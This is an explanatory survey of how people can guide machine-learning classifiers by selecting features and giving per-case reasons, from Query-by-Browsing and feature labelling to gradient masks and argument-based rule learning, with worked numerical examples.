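# Human-Selected Features and Local Rules as Ways to Align Machine Learning with Human Concepts

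## What can a person tell a learning system besides the right answers?

Supervised machine learning builds a decision-making program by fitting it to examples. Each example consists of features, which are measured properties of a case such as the words in an email or an employee's salary, and a label, which is the answer a person gave for that case, such as "accept" or "reject". A learning algorithm searches for a pattern that links the features to the labels. The result is a model, which can label new cases. A model that sorts cases into categories is a classifier. People who train classifiers usually supply only labels, even though they have a concept in mind (the distinction they draw when they sort the cases, whether or not they could state it fully) and can often say why a particular case falls on one side of it.

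One way to use that extra knowledge is human feature selection, in which a person tells the learner which features to use or ignore, either for all cases or for one. Another is a local rule, a condition that a person gives to explain a single case, such as "rejected because the salary is large", and claims only for similar cases. Both belong to interactive machine learning, the study of systems that people shape through repeated exchanges with a model. Much of this work is meant for end users, who teach or use a system without training in machine learning. Researchers hope that a model will need fewer labels to reach a given accuracy and will base its decisions on reasons the user would recognise.

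### Decision trees and Query-by-Browsing

Many of the models in this field are decision trees or sets of rules, because people can read them. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case's features. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which carries a label. Each route from the top question to a leaf is a rule, such as "if the balance is below the overdraft limit and the customer is at least 100 pounds overdrawn, select the record." Decision trees resemble the way people deliberately sort things. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) recounts that psychological experiments on how people learn concepts inspired the first algorithms for learning decision trees.

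In *Query by Browsing*, Dix and Patrick (1994) put such an algorithm inside a database tool of the same name. A user scrolls through a listing of records, ticking some that are wanted and crossing some that are not. The system then infers a query, a formal statement of which records to retrieve. It highlights every record the query selects and also displays the query's text. The highlighting helps a user who is unsure how to read the text, while the text shows details that the highlighting can't, such as whether the salary cut-off is 15,000 or 15,500 when nobody in the listing earns an amount between the two.

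The underlying algorithm is a variant of the computer scientist Ross Quinlan's ID3. Dix and Patrick work through it with six bank customers. The user ticks two of them, one who is 101 pounds overdrawn against a limit of 100 and one who is 7,329 overdrawn against a limit of 5,000, and crosses the other four. ID3 tests every available single question and picks the one that best separates ticks from crosses. The separation is measured by entropy, which is how mixed a group is. If p is the share of ticked customers in a group, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p), which is 0 for a group of one kind and 1 for an even mixture. The entropy of the six customers is about 0.92. The question "is the balance below the overdraft limit?" puts three crosses on one side and two ticks and a cross on the other, which lowers the average entropy, weighted by group size, to about 0.46. ID3 then repeats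 the procedure on the mixed group, where "is the balance above −100?" separates the two ticks from the remaining cross.

However, a shorter tree needs only the question "is the title Mr?", because the two ticked customers happen to be the only ones in the table with that title. ID3 would choose this tree unless someone had forbidden the use of gender. Dix and Patrick point out that this answer is not wrong, since it explains the examples, and that several different trees can usually explain the same set. The problem gets worse as examples become scarce. Near the leaves of a complex tree, only one or two records of each kind may remain, and almost any property will distinguish them. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem overfitting, which means that a model fits accidents of its training data and performs worse on new data.

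### What three labels leave open

*Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between labels and concept with a table of employees. The user has rejected two people, accepted one, and left one unmarked.

| Name | Department | Salary | User's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet Davies | Accounts | 16,000 | reject |
| Eugene Warbuck-Smyth | Accounts | 17,500 | reject |
| Fredrick Blogia | Cleaning | 7,500 | none |
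| Mary O'Hara | Cleaning | 5,670 | accept |

Department alone explains the three labels, with Accounts rejected and Cleaning accepted. So does salary alone, with a cut-off anywhere between 5,670 and 16,000. A label for Blogia would rule out one of these explanations only if the user rejects him. Cleaning would then contain both answers, so department alone could not explain the labels, and the salary cut-off would have to lie below 7,500.

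An accountant on 5,000 would show which rule the user meant, since the two rules give opposite answers for that person, but the firm may not employ one. If every accountant earns more than every cleaner, the user could label the entire staff without giving the algorithm any reason to prefer salary to department. The two rules would give different answers only later, when the firm hired someone new or changed its pay scales. Dix and Patrick had similarly pointed out that when a query will be reused as the database changes, checking every current record does not confirm that the query is the right one. A user who can say "I was looking at the salary" gives the algorithm information that even labels for the whole staff would not contain.

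### From naming a feature to stating a threshold

Dix and colleagues use the table to show several ways a user can say this, some more specific than others. The simplest is to pick columns for the whole task. They remark that this is arguably less an explanation than an instruction about which inputs to use, and that existing algorithms can follow it easily if someone removes the other columns. A user who says "I rejected Davies because of her salary" is picking a column for one row, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by giving a reason. The user can then add a direction or an exact condition.

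| Input | Example | What the algorithm still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for the whole task | "Use salary, ignore department" | Whether high or low salaries count against a person, and the cut-off |
| Feature for one row | "Davies: because of salary" | The same, and whether salary matters for anyone else |
| Direction for one row | "Davies: because salary is large" | What counts as large, and for whom |
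| Exact threshold for one row | "Davies: because salary is over 10,000" | How far the condition extends beyond Davies |

More precise input leaves less for the algorithm to estimate, but it also gives the user more to get wrong. Someone may be certain that salary was the reason but have only a rough idea where "large" begins. A direction is useful here because the user can say that the salary was large and let the algorithm estimate the threshold from the labelled rows.

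A local reason need not apply to every case. Dix and colleagues describe a selection panel that explains one appointment by a PhD and a high publication rate, and another by long industrial experience and large grant income. The two reasons conflict if they are read as general rules. Listeners normally take each as a reason for choosing candidates like the one appointed, and only sometimes press the panel on cases where the two would lead to different choices.

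An algorithm can treat any of these statements as a hard constraint, which the learned model must satisfy, or as a soft constraint, a preference that it may override for a penalty. Dix and colleagues allow for both, and suggest that the choice should depend on how expert the user is. Dix and Patrick had already leaned towards soft constraints in 1994. They argued that a bank might want its system to favour questions about money over questions about titles and addresses, but that banning the personal questions would fail when the user was looking for a personal attribute.

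### Reactions, weights and new vocabulary

Users can give all of the inputs in the table above before any model exists, but they can also react to what a system has produced. In the 1994 version of Query-by-Browsing, a user could accept the inferred query, ignore it and carry on marking records, reject it with a "no" button, or qualify it with a "Yes but ..." button and then indicate that it selected too many records or too few. Dix and Patrick found the "no" button awkward because it doesn't show what is wrong with the query. They proposed letting the user edit the query directly, for example by changing a salary cut-off from 1,500 to 1,550. They noted that the system would then have to track which parts the user had written so that later learning did not overwrite them.

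When a model is too complex to read, the user may instead correct an explanation of one of its decisions. A typical correction is that the answer is right but the reason is wrong. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, a survey by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), starts from EluciDebug, an email sorter that displayed the words behind each decision and let users raise or lower a word's importance for a category. A feature label is a statement that a word indicates a particular class, as "awful" indicates a negative review. It resembles the direction in the employee table, except that it applies to every case.

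A person can also say how important each feature is. Dix and colleagues imagine a doctor who explains a diagnosis by giving an importance of 0.8 to a raised white blood cell count, 0.4 to fever and 0.2 to the patient's history. The format mirrors the output of SHAP, a widely used method that calculates how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction, so the doctor's numbers could be compared with the model's. Dix and colleagues class these numbers as soft constraints because they describe relative influence and set no condition that a case could pass or fail.

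Sometimes a person explains an answer with a feature that has no column in the data. A doctor who attributes a diagnosis to an "irregular heart rhythm" is looking at the same heart trace as the algorithm and naming a pattern in it. Dix and colleagues call this an intermediate feature, because it lies between the raw data and the final answer, and the algorithm has to learn to recognise it from the cases that the doctor has marked. They distinguish it from something the doctor observes at the bedside, such as a patient's grey pallor, which adds a new column to the data.

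Users may also give comparative reasons. Some systems challenge a user whose new label seems to clash with an earlier one by showing a very similar case with a different label. The user might answer that property A is much larger in the new case. Dix and colleagues observe that splitting this answer into two separate reasons, one for each case, would no longer record everything the two cases have in common.

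### What people offer when nobody restricts them

Two small studies suggest which of these inputs people volunteer. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students without computer science backgrounds printouts of Enron emails, each with the folder an algorithm had chosen for it and an explanation of the choice. The students could write or say whatever they liked to improve the sorting. Their comments contained 331 suggestions and criticisms that the researchers could classify. Of these, 53 percent concerned which words the algorithm should or should not consider, 12 percent the weight of a feature, and 5 percent combinations of features. Another 4 percent involved relations outside the text of a message, such as the fact that its sender chaired the company.

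Stumpf and colleagues judged that existing algorithms could use about 27 percent of the suggestions without significant changes, and a further 24 percent with more difficulty, because those drew on common-sense knowledge. They did not retrain any models on the suggestions, so the study is evidence that people have plenty of such input and are willing to give it, but not that it improves models. The form of the explanation also influenced the replies, with keyword lists prompting 69 percent of the comments about weights.

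*Beyond Feature Relevance* describes a pilot study from around 2009 in which Gajos asked people to choose between pairs of digital cameras and explain each choice in their own words. Some named a feature ("I hate AA batteries"). Others gave thresholds, combinations of brand and type, or trade-offs, such as giving up AA batteries for a price difference of 250 dollars. Some mentioned a touch screen, which was in the written description but not in a column of its own. When Gajos added the reasons to the training data, combinations and thresholds improved predictions modestly, and more than named features did. His two-page summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the gains, so it is weak quantitative evidence, but it suggests that the finer distinctions in the employee table correspond to things people say unprompted.

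### From proposal to working tool

*Talking Back* is a workshop paper that proposes designs and offers its suggestions for algorithms as a starting point. It reports no experiment. Alan Dix, who co-wrote it, has since built part of what it describes. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) announced a new version of the tool on 20 March 2025, a few days before the workshop. A user can click a column heading to mark the column as important or to have the system ignore it, and can mark a single cell as important or unimportant for its row. In Dix's demonstration, the tool first produces a query that relies on the name "Tom". Marking the wage column as important, or the "Tom" cell as unimportant, leads to a query without the name.

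The announcement describes no control for stating a direction or a threshold. The algorithm cannot use an ignored column, but the other marks only shift its preferences, and Dix warns that it may not always be able to follow them. He reports no evaluation with users. In the documentation, *Query-by-Browsing*, he describes the support for user explanations as limited and mainly a proof of concept.

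### Agreement with decisions, with reasons, and a model people can read

*Talking Back* aims to make machine judgments and explanations align more closely with human concepts. Alignment in this sense is how far a model's decisions, and the grounds for them, match those of the person it learns from. Writers on the subject often also have in mind that the person can understand the model. A model can match a person's decisions, match their grounds, or be understandable to them without having the other two properties.

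Agreement with the user's decisions is the easiest to measure. Researchers set some labelled cases aside before training and compare the model's answers on them with the user's. They normally divide these cases into a development set, which they use to guide changes to the model, such as how deep a tree may grow, and a test set, which they use only to judge the final model. They keep the two separate because a score on data that influenced the design tends to be too high.

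The percentage of correct answers can mislead when one class is rare. If a user wants 10 records out of 100, a model that selects nothing is right about 90 percent of them. Researchers therefore often report precision, the share of selected records that the user wanted, and recall, the share of wanted records that the model selected. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. In the same example, a model that selects eight records, six of them correctly, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67.

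The score also depends on whose labels count as correct. In the study by Stumpf and colleagues, the algorithm and the student both disagreed with the mailbox's original owner in 22 percent of cases. The researchers suspected that the owner knew things the students did not and may have misfiled some messages. A model that fits a student's idea of the folders could therefore score poorly against the owner's labels.

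Requiring a model to share the user's reasons is stricter than requiring it to match their decisions, and researchers disagree on whether it is necessary. Ilievski and colleagues hold that people and machines can work together effectively as long as the output matches human concepts, even if the process behind it does not. Teso and colleagues stress the danger in that position, because image classifiers can reach high accuracy by relying on watermarks that happen to accompany one class, then fail on images without them. The employee table shows why testing may not reveal such a problem. As long as accountants earn more than cleaners, a model that rejects people for working in Accounts will match every decision of a user who rejects them for their pay. Matching decisions are therefore enough only if the test includes cases where the competing reasons lead to different decisions, and someone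 has to suspect the competing reason before they can look for such cases.

A user can understand a model and still disagree with it. The rule "Title is Mr" is very easy to read, but no bank employee looking for risky overdrafts would endorse it. Conversely, a neural network might weigh salary just as the user does but give the user no readable rule. Researchers test understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do. Nearly all of the 13 students could say where the rule-based and keyword-based sorters would file a new message, but only 4 could do so for a sorter that explained its choices by showing a similar email. A readable model helps people find the other kinds of failure. Dix first described Query-by-Browsing in 1992 to warn that learning systems might pick up social, gender and ethnic bias without anyone seeing it. The system shows its query on the screen so that a user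 can notice the word "Mr" and object.

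## How does a learner use the features a person selects?

A bank employee who objects to a query based on the word "Mr" can tell the system to ignore the title column. The simplest way to do this is to delete the column before training, which works with any learning algorithm because the algorithm never receives the values. Deletion is a hard constraint that applies to every case. It can help when labels are scarce, because a table with fewer columns has fewer patterns that fit the labels by chance.

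Letting a person choose which columns to keep causes trouble when the person leaves out one that the task needs. *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) describes a news collection that contains stories about Hurricane Mitch and Hurricane George. Words such as "storm" and "damage" are common in both groups, so a person would naturally pick "Mitch" as the word that distinguishes them. It appears in none of the George stories, but in only 42 percent of the Mitch stories. If the person keeps that word and deletes all the others, the remaining 58 percent of the Mitch stories become identical to the George stories, with a zero in the only column left, and a classifier has to give them all the same answer. More training examples would not help, because they would lack the same information.

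Deleting a column doesn't always remove its influence either. In the employee table, both accountants earn more than both cleaners, so a salary cut-off can reproduce a rule about departments even after the department column is deleted.

### Scaling the words a person marks

Raghavan and colleagues expected people to make mistakes, so they looked for a less drastic method than deleting features. Their system learns one topic at a time, using a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM multiplies each word count by a weight, adds the results and assigns a class depending on whether the total is above a threshold. Among the weights that separate the labelled documents, it chooses those that leave the widest gap between the classes, which amounts to keeping the weights as small as possible.

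The system starts with one document on the topic and one off it. In each round, the person labels the document the system is least certain about. The system then retrains and shows the person ten words chosen by information gain, the drop in entropy that ID3 also uses to choose a question. The person ticks any word that would help to separate the topic from everything else. They don't say whether the word indicates that a document is on or off the topic, because the SVM can learn that from the labelled documents. Raghavan and colleagues simulated these exchanges for 15 topics. For five, they used word judgments they had collected from people beforehand. For the other ten, they treated the words in existing written descriptions of the topics as the ticked ones.

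The system then multiplies the counts of every ticked word by a number *a* and the counts of all other words by a number *b*. Raghavan and colleagues set *a* to 10 and *b* to 1. In their example, the on-topic document contains word 1 once and word 2 twice, and the off-topic document contains word 1 twice and word 2 once. An SVM trained on this pair gives the two words weights of equal size. If the person ticks word 1, its counts become 10 and 20, and its weight becomes ten times as large as that of word 2. This happens because SVM training penalizes large weights, and a word with larger counts needs less weight to have the same effect. Each occurrence of word 1 also now counts as ten, so adding one changes the total 100 times as much as adding an occurrence of word 2.

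Setting *b* to 0 would turn scaling back into deletion. With *b* at 1, the classifier can still learn a weight for a word the person overlooked as more documents are labelled. One participant didn't mark "ct" as useful for finding stories about company earnings, because she didn't realise it stood for "cents" until she read the documents. Under deletion, the classifier could never have used the word. Marking a useless word does more damage than overlooking a useful one, since scaling magnifies any accidental pattern it has in the few documents labelled so far. Like deletion, scaling affects every document.

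### Giving each word a class

When a person only ticks a word, the learner has to infer from the labeled examples which class the word indicates. A feature label gives the class directly. Raghavan and Allan (2007), in *An InterActive Algorithm For Asking And Incorporating Feature Feedback*, had their system ask whether a word was more likely to occur in relevant or irrelevant documents, with "don't know" as the default answer. They then turned each answer into an artificial training document containing only that word.

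Suppose someone labels "puck" as a hockey word in a task that separates hockey from baseball. The artificial document has a value *r* for "puck", zero for every other word, and the label "hockey". An SVM tries to give each hockey document a score of at least 1, which for this document means *r* × (weight of "puck") + *c* ≥ 1, where *c* is a constant that sets the threshold. If *c* is 0, meeting this condition takes a weight of at least 1 when *r* is 1, and at least 2 when *r* is 0.5. A smaller *r* therefore strengthens the person's claim that "puck" indicates hockey.

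The constraint is soft because an SVM can misclassify a training document in exchange for a penalty. In one version, Raghavan and Allan divided this penalty by the number of words the person had labelled, so that a long list of words would not overwhelm the real documents. A mistaken feature label then acts much like a mislabelled training document, which other documents can outweigh. They also described using the same word labels to give provisional labels to unlabelled documents that contain those words. The more words a document contains from one class, the more confident its provisional label. A mistake affects more of the training data in this method, because every unlabelled document with the mislabelled word can become a slightly wrong training example.

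Other classifiers use the same information differently. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) presented DUALIST, a tool that learns from labels on both words and documents. According to *End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013), DUALIST adjusts the starting assumptions of naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates how often each word occurs in each class. Labelling "awful" as negative is roughly equivalent to adding imaginary occurrences of the word to the negative reviews before counting begins. If the designer adds ten, then ten real occurrences in positive reviews roughly cancel them. A wrong feature label therefore matters less as real data accumulates, but in the meantime it affects every review containing the word.

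### Matching expected proportions

Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, train a classifier using only feature labels and unlabelled documents. They use each feature label to estimate the proportion of each class among the documents containing that word. If someone labels "puck" as a hockey word, they assume that about 90 percent of the documents containing "puck" are about hockey. When a word indicates several classes, those classes share the 90 percent equally and the remaining classes share the other 10. For example, if a word indicates two of three classes, the expected proportions are 45, 45 and 10 percent.

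The model is a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight for each class and converts the weighted sums into probabilities. During training, the algorithm collects the unlabelled documents that contain "puck", averages the model's predicted probabilities over them, and compares that average with the expected proportions. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of *r* × log(*r*/*m*) over all classes, where *r* is the expected share of a class and *m* is the model's average share. The divergence is 0 when the proportions match and grows as they differ more.

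If the model's average for hockey is 60 percent, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. At 80 percent it falls to about 0.04, and at 90 percent to 0. At 99 percent it rises again to about 0.14, so the model also pays for being too sure of the word. The algorithm looks for the weights θ that make the following total as small as possible, where the first sum runs over the labelled words and the second over all the weights:

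Σ KL(expected ‖ predicted) + Σ θ² / 2σ²

The second term keeps the weights small, and Druck and colleagues set σ to 1. It also helps the model learn about words that nobody labelled. If "goal" often occurs in the same documents as "puck", the model can meet its target for "puck" by giving some weight to both words. The penalty is smaller for two weights of 1 than for a single weight of 2, because the squares add up to 2 instead of 4. The model therefore learns that "goal" suggests hockey, and can apply this to documents that don't contain "puck".

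The requirement applies only to the average across all documents containing "puck". If nine of ten such documents are about hockey and one is about a baseball player who also skates, the model can classify all ten correctly and still match the expected 90 percent. Scaling and artificial documents give a person no comparable way to state how many exceptions to expect.

People supply only the class that a word suggests, not the percentage. Druck and colleagues doubted that people could estimate proportions accurately, and thought rough values would be enough. They also let people discard words such as "the" that don't suggest any particular class.

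Suppose, however, that someone labels "period" as a hockey word in a collection where half the messages containing it are about baseball. The algorithm still rewards the model for classifying 90 percent of the messages containing "period" as hockey, and the error can spread to words that often appear with it. Other feature labels and the preference for small weights may reduce the error, but there are no labelled documents to correct it. Druck and colleagues note that a designer could add a term for labelled documents. A handful may not help much, though. Das and colleagues tried this with six labelled documents per class and found that the extra term had a negligible effect.

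### Choosing which examples count

The research group behind the 2013 article had earlier introduced a different approach in *End-User Feature Labeling* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011), which uses feature labels to decide which training examples should count most when the system classifies a new document. The method builds on locally weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the training data, while the locally weighted version fits a new set for each document it classifies and gives more influence to the training documents that resemble that document.

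Without feature labels, the distance between two documents is 1 minus their cosine similarity, a measure of how far they use the same words in the same proportions. Wong and colleagues multiply this distance by a factor that depends on the labelled words in the new document and on the class of the training document:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) × [1 − (own − other / (M − 1))]

"Own" is the total value of the words in the new document that the user has assigned to the training document's class. "Other" is the total for words assigned to different classes, and M is the number of classes. A word's value reflects how often it occurs in the document and how rare it is elsewhere. The algorithm treats a negative distance as zero. The training document's influence is exp(−distance²/k²), where k controls how quickly influence fades with distance.

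Wong and colleagues worked with newsgroup messages about computers, items for sale, medicine and outer space. Suppose a user has labelled "disk" as a computer word and "price" as a sale word, and a new message has a value of 0.6 for "disk" and 0.3 for "price". Three training messages, each from a different class, are all at an ordinary distance of 0.8 from it. With k set to 1, each would have an influence of 0.53 without feature labels. The labels change these influences as follows.

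| Class of training message | Own | Other / 3 | Multiplier | New distance | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| For sale | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Medicine | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

The computer message now has two and a half times the influence of the medical one, even if it doesn't contain the word "disk". This could be useful when training data is scarce, because a user may know that "disk" matters before any labelled message contains the word, when an ordinary classifier would have no basis for giving it a weight.

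Here, "local" refers to how the algorithm fits its models, not to how many messages a user's label affects. Labelling "disk" affects how the algorithm treats every new message that contains the word, but has no effect on other messages, because their multiplier is 1. If the user wrongly assigns "disk" to medicine, medical examples gain influence whenever a new message contains the word. This makes the algorithm more likely to classify the message as medical but does not guarantee it, because the algorithm still fits its model to the words and labels of the training messages.

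This flexibility requires the algorithm to train a model for each new message, but Das and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for the small training sets they have in mind. They also extended the method to use unlabelled messages by linking each message to its nearest neighbours. Similarity passes along chains of these links, so a labelled message can influence a new one even if they share few words.

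### Penalising the use of irrelevant features

All the methods so far apply the user's statement about a feature to every example in which the feature occurs. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) let a person mark a feature as irrelevant for one training example and leave it unmarked for another. They argue that a single list of important features makes sense only if a feature's importance is the same in every example, whereas many features matter only in particular examples.

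The method relies on gradients. The gradient of a model's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. If the gradient is zero for an example, a small change in the feature would not affect the output for that example. Calculating gradients takes little computation for neural networks and logistic regressions. Decision trees don't suit the method because their output stays constant until a feature crosses a cut-off and then jumps.

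The person's marks form a table of zeros and ones called a mask, written A. An entry Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should be irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises this loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. The middle term, which is new, squares the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each marked feature, so a model that relies on marked features has a larger loss. The number λ₁ sets the strength of this penalty. The last term keeps the model's weights small.

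In the employee table, the user rejected Davies, an accountant on a high salary, and accepted O'Hara, a cleaner on a low salary. We can code a high salary and Accounts as 1, and a low salary and Cleaning as −1. A logistic regression computes a score z = w₁ × salary + w₂ × department and gives a probability of rejection p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Any weights that add up to 2 give Davies a score of 2 and O'Hara a score of −2, so the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.88 in each case. The first term of the loss is 0.254 however that total is split between the two weights, so the labels provide no basis for preferring salary to department.

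Now the user marks department as irrelevant for Davies. With two classes, the log-probabilities sum to log p + log(1 − p), and the gradient of this sum with respect to department is w₂ × (1 − 2p). For Davies this is about −0.76 × w₂. With λ₁ at 0.1, and ignoring the small penalty on weights, the losses are as follows.

| Weight on salary | Weight on department | Label term | Mask term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
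| 0 | 2 | 0.254 | 0.232 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.254 | 0.058 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.254 |

The single mark means that relying on salary incurs a smaller penalty, although every model in the table gives the same answers for both employees. The user said "because of her salary," but the method needs the negative version, that department was irrelevant. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant one should be. In a dataset with fifty columns, turning "because of her salary" into a mask would mean ruling out 49 others, including some the person may have forgotten to mention.

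In two-class problems, the gradient w₂ × (1 − 2p) is zero when p is 0.5, whatever the weight on department. So if the model gives both classes equal probability for Davies, there is no penalty for using her department. The label term counteracts this because it penalises a prediction of 0.5.

Whether a mark on one case affects other cases depends on the model. A logistic regression has one weight for department, so a mark on Davies reduces the influence of department for everyone. A neural network's gradients can differ between examples, so it may ignore department for cases similar to Davies but use it elsewhere. Ross and colleagues built a toy set of tiny images in which two rules separated the classes equally well, one using the colours of the corners and the other using three pixels in the top row. Their network consistently learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made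 it switch to the other rule, but this took marks on about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of the set. Fifty were enough when every small batch of training images included some marked ones. A few marks can therefore change a network's general rule, but one mark on one case is not guaranteed to.

Ross and colleagues made the penalty soft because they expected even human-provided masks to be imprecise. If a person wrongly marks a useful feature, training moves the model towards any substitute that fits the labels. If there is no substitute, dropping the feature increases the label term, so the model may continue to use it, depending on λ₁. Designers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if the misleading pattern occurs there too, the model that relies on it will score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label and mask terms are of similar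 size, as in the top row of the table. If λ₁ is far too large, the labels have little effect and the model does no better than guessing.

Someone who can't say in advance which features are irrelevant may still recognise a bad reason when they see it. Ross and colleagues propose training a model with no features marked as irrelevant, then marking those with the largest gradients and training again. Repeating this produces a series of models that rely on different features, and an expert can choose among them. The approach works less well for data such as photographs, where a single pixel means little on its own and a mask is hard to specify.

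### Grading the importance of features

A tick or a mask allows only two levels of importance. The doctor in *Talking Back* used three (0.8, 0.4 and 0.2). Dix and colleagues suggest ways for neural networks and trees to use such numbers as soft constraints, but did not build or test them in that paper.

For trees, they propose adding a weight to the score that the algorithm uses to choose each question. They suggest this for gradient-boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many small trees, but the six bank customers from the first section show how it could work in a single tree. Without weights, ID3 chooses the question about title, which lowers the entropy by 0.92, over the question of whether the balance is below the overdraft limit, which lowers it by 0.46. If the user gives balance an importance of 1 and title an importance of 0.4, and the algorithm multiplies each drop in entropy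 by these numbers, balance scores 0.46 and title 0.37, so the algorithm chooses the question about balance. With an importance of 0.6, title would score 0.55 and still be chosen, despite the user's preference for balance.

The user's preference has to affect which questions the tree chooses, because scaling the columns would not have the same effect. If every salary became ten times larger, the tree would move its cut-off from 10,000 to 100,000 and sort people exactly as before. A preference built into the choice of questions would apply at every point in the tree, even if the user had a single customer in mind. Giving a useful feature too little importance would delay its appearance in the tree, but a strong enough pattern in the data could still bring it in.

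For neural networks, Dix and colleagues propose a higher learning rate for connections associated with important features. The learning rate controls how much training adjusts a weight after each example. In the employee table, where salary and department explain the labels equally well, training could then put most of the weight on salary. The preference would probably matter less with plentiful data. In a simple model such as logistic regression, if the labels determine a single best set of weights, training for long enough will reach it at any reasonable learning rate.

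Existing methods could also accept graded input with modest changes. Ross and colleagues mention weighted masks as a possible extension. The doctor's importance values might then become mask values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, with the heaviest penalty on the least important feature. Druck and colleagues suggest letting people describe a word as, for example, "strongly indicative" of a class, and this description could then determine the expected proportion. Neither group tested its suggestion.

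A doctor may also give fever an importance of 0.4 for one patient and 0.9 for another, and the average would not describe either case. Dix and colleagues suggest grouping examples with similar importance values, so that a model could learn several ways of reaching the same diagnosis. They leave open how an algorithm would decide which group a new patient belongs to. They also suggest giving more weight to the judgments of more experienced people.

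## How does a learner use a reason given for one case?

When a user says "I rejected Davies because of her salary", the learner must work out which other cases the reason applies to. Argument-based machine learning does this for sets of if-then rules. Experts give reasons for chosen training examples, and the learned rules must contain those reasons. Možina's doctoral thesis, *Argumentirano strojno učenje* (2009), describes the method and builds on papers from 2006 and 2007 he wrote with Jure Žabkar and Ivan Bratko.

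### Learning rules without reasons

Možina's method extends CN2, a rule learner by Clark and Niblett. He illustrates both with five people who applied to a bank for credit.

| Applicant | Bank's decision | Hair | Account | Rich | Regular job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss White | approved | blond | positive | no | yes |
| Miss Silver | approved | blond | positive | yes | yes |
| Mr Bond | approved | blond | negative | yes | no |
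| Mrs Brown | refused | brown | negative | no | yes |
| Mr Grey | refused | grey | positive | no | no |

CN2 learns rules for one class at a time. To find a rule for approvals, it starts with a rule that has no conditions and so covers everyone. It tries adding each possible condition, keeps the best few resulting rules (usually five), and adds further conditions to those. After finding the best rule, it sets aside the approved applicants whom the rule covers and looks for another rule to cover the rest.

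The original CN2 scores rules with the Laplace formula. If a rule covers *n* people and is right about *s* of them, its score in a two-class problem is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The formula favours rules that have proved themselves on more cases. "Blond" covers three people, all approved, and scores 0.80. "Rich" covers two, both approved, and scores 0.75. "Regular job" and "positive account" are each right about two people out of three and score 0.60. Adding a condition to "blond" would only reduce the number of people it covers, so CN2 learns:

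IF hair = blond THEN approve

This rule is short and fits all five decisions, but as Možina remarks, it may not make much sense to a financial expert.

### Adding a reason for Miss White

An expert can attach two kinds of argument to an example. A positive argument uses the word "because", as in "Miss White received credit because she has a regular job". A negative argument uses "despite", as in "Miss White received credit despite not being rich", and names something that counted against the decision. In ABCN2, Možina's extension of CN2, a rule properly covers an example with arguments only if it meets three requirements:

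- The example satisfies all the rule's conditions.
- The rule contains all the reasons from at least one positive argument.
- The rule does not contain all the reasons from any negative argument.

With the two arguments above, the requirements sort some possible approval rules as follows.

| Conditions for approval | Applicants covered | Acceptable for Miss White? |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | Bond, White, Silver | No, lacks the regular job |
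| Blond, not rich | White | No, lacks the job and uses "not rich" |
| Regular job, not rich | White, Brown | No, uses "not rich" |
| Regular job, blond | White, Silver | Yes |
| Regular job, positive account | White, Silver | Yes |

ABCN2 finds such a rule by starting its search from the expert's reason instead of from an empty rule. "Regular job" alone also covers Mrs Brown, whom the bank refused, so the algorithm looks for a further condition that is true of Miss White. Možina gives this as the kind of rule that should result:

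IF regular job = yes AND account = positive THEN approve

The five rows do not determine this choice, because "regular job and blond" fits them equally well. The expert could exclude that rule with another of Možina's negative arguments, that Miss White received credit despite being blond. A positive argument ensures that the expert's reason appears in the rule, but it doesn't stop the algorithm from adding an irrelevant condition.

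If the expert gives only a direction, such as "salary is high", ABCN2 sets the threshold at the explained example's value and then relaxes it as long as the rule improves. For Davies, the threshold would start at 16,000, which already covers both rejected employees.

The expert's reason can be false as a general rule and still be useful. Možina tried the method on a table of 101 animals, using an encyclopedia as his expert, and explained that the tortoise is a reptile because it has a backbone and lays eggs. Most birds and fish also fit that description. ABCN2 used the other animals in the table to add two conditions, that the animal is not aquatic and has no feathers, which separated reptiles from fish and birds.

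The argument for Miss White does not restrict how the algorithm explains other applicants. The new rule does not cover Mr Bond, who has no regular job. The basic version of ABCN2 sets aside the approved applicants already covered and uses ordinary CN2 for the rest. "Rich" and "blond" both distinguish Mr Bond from the two people the bank refused, so CN2 may choose the rule about hair again, and that rule would also cover Miss White.

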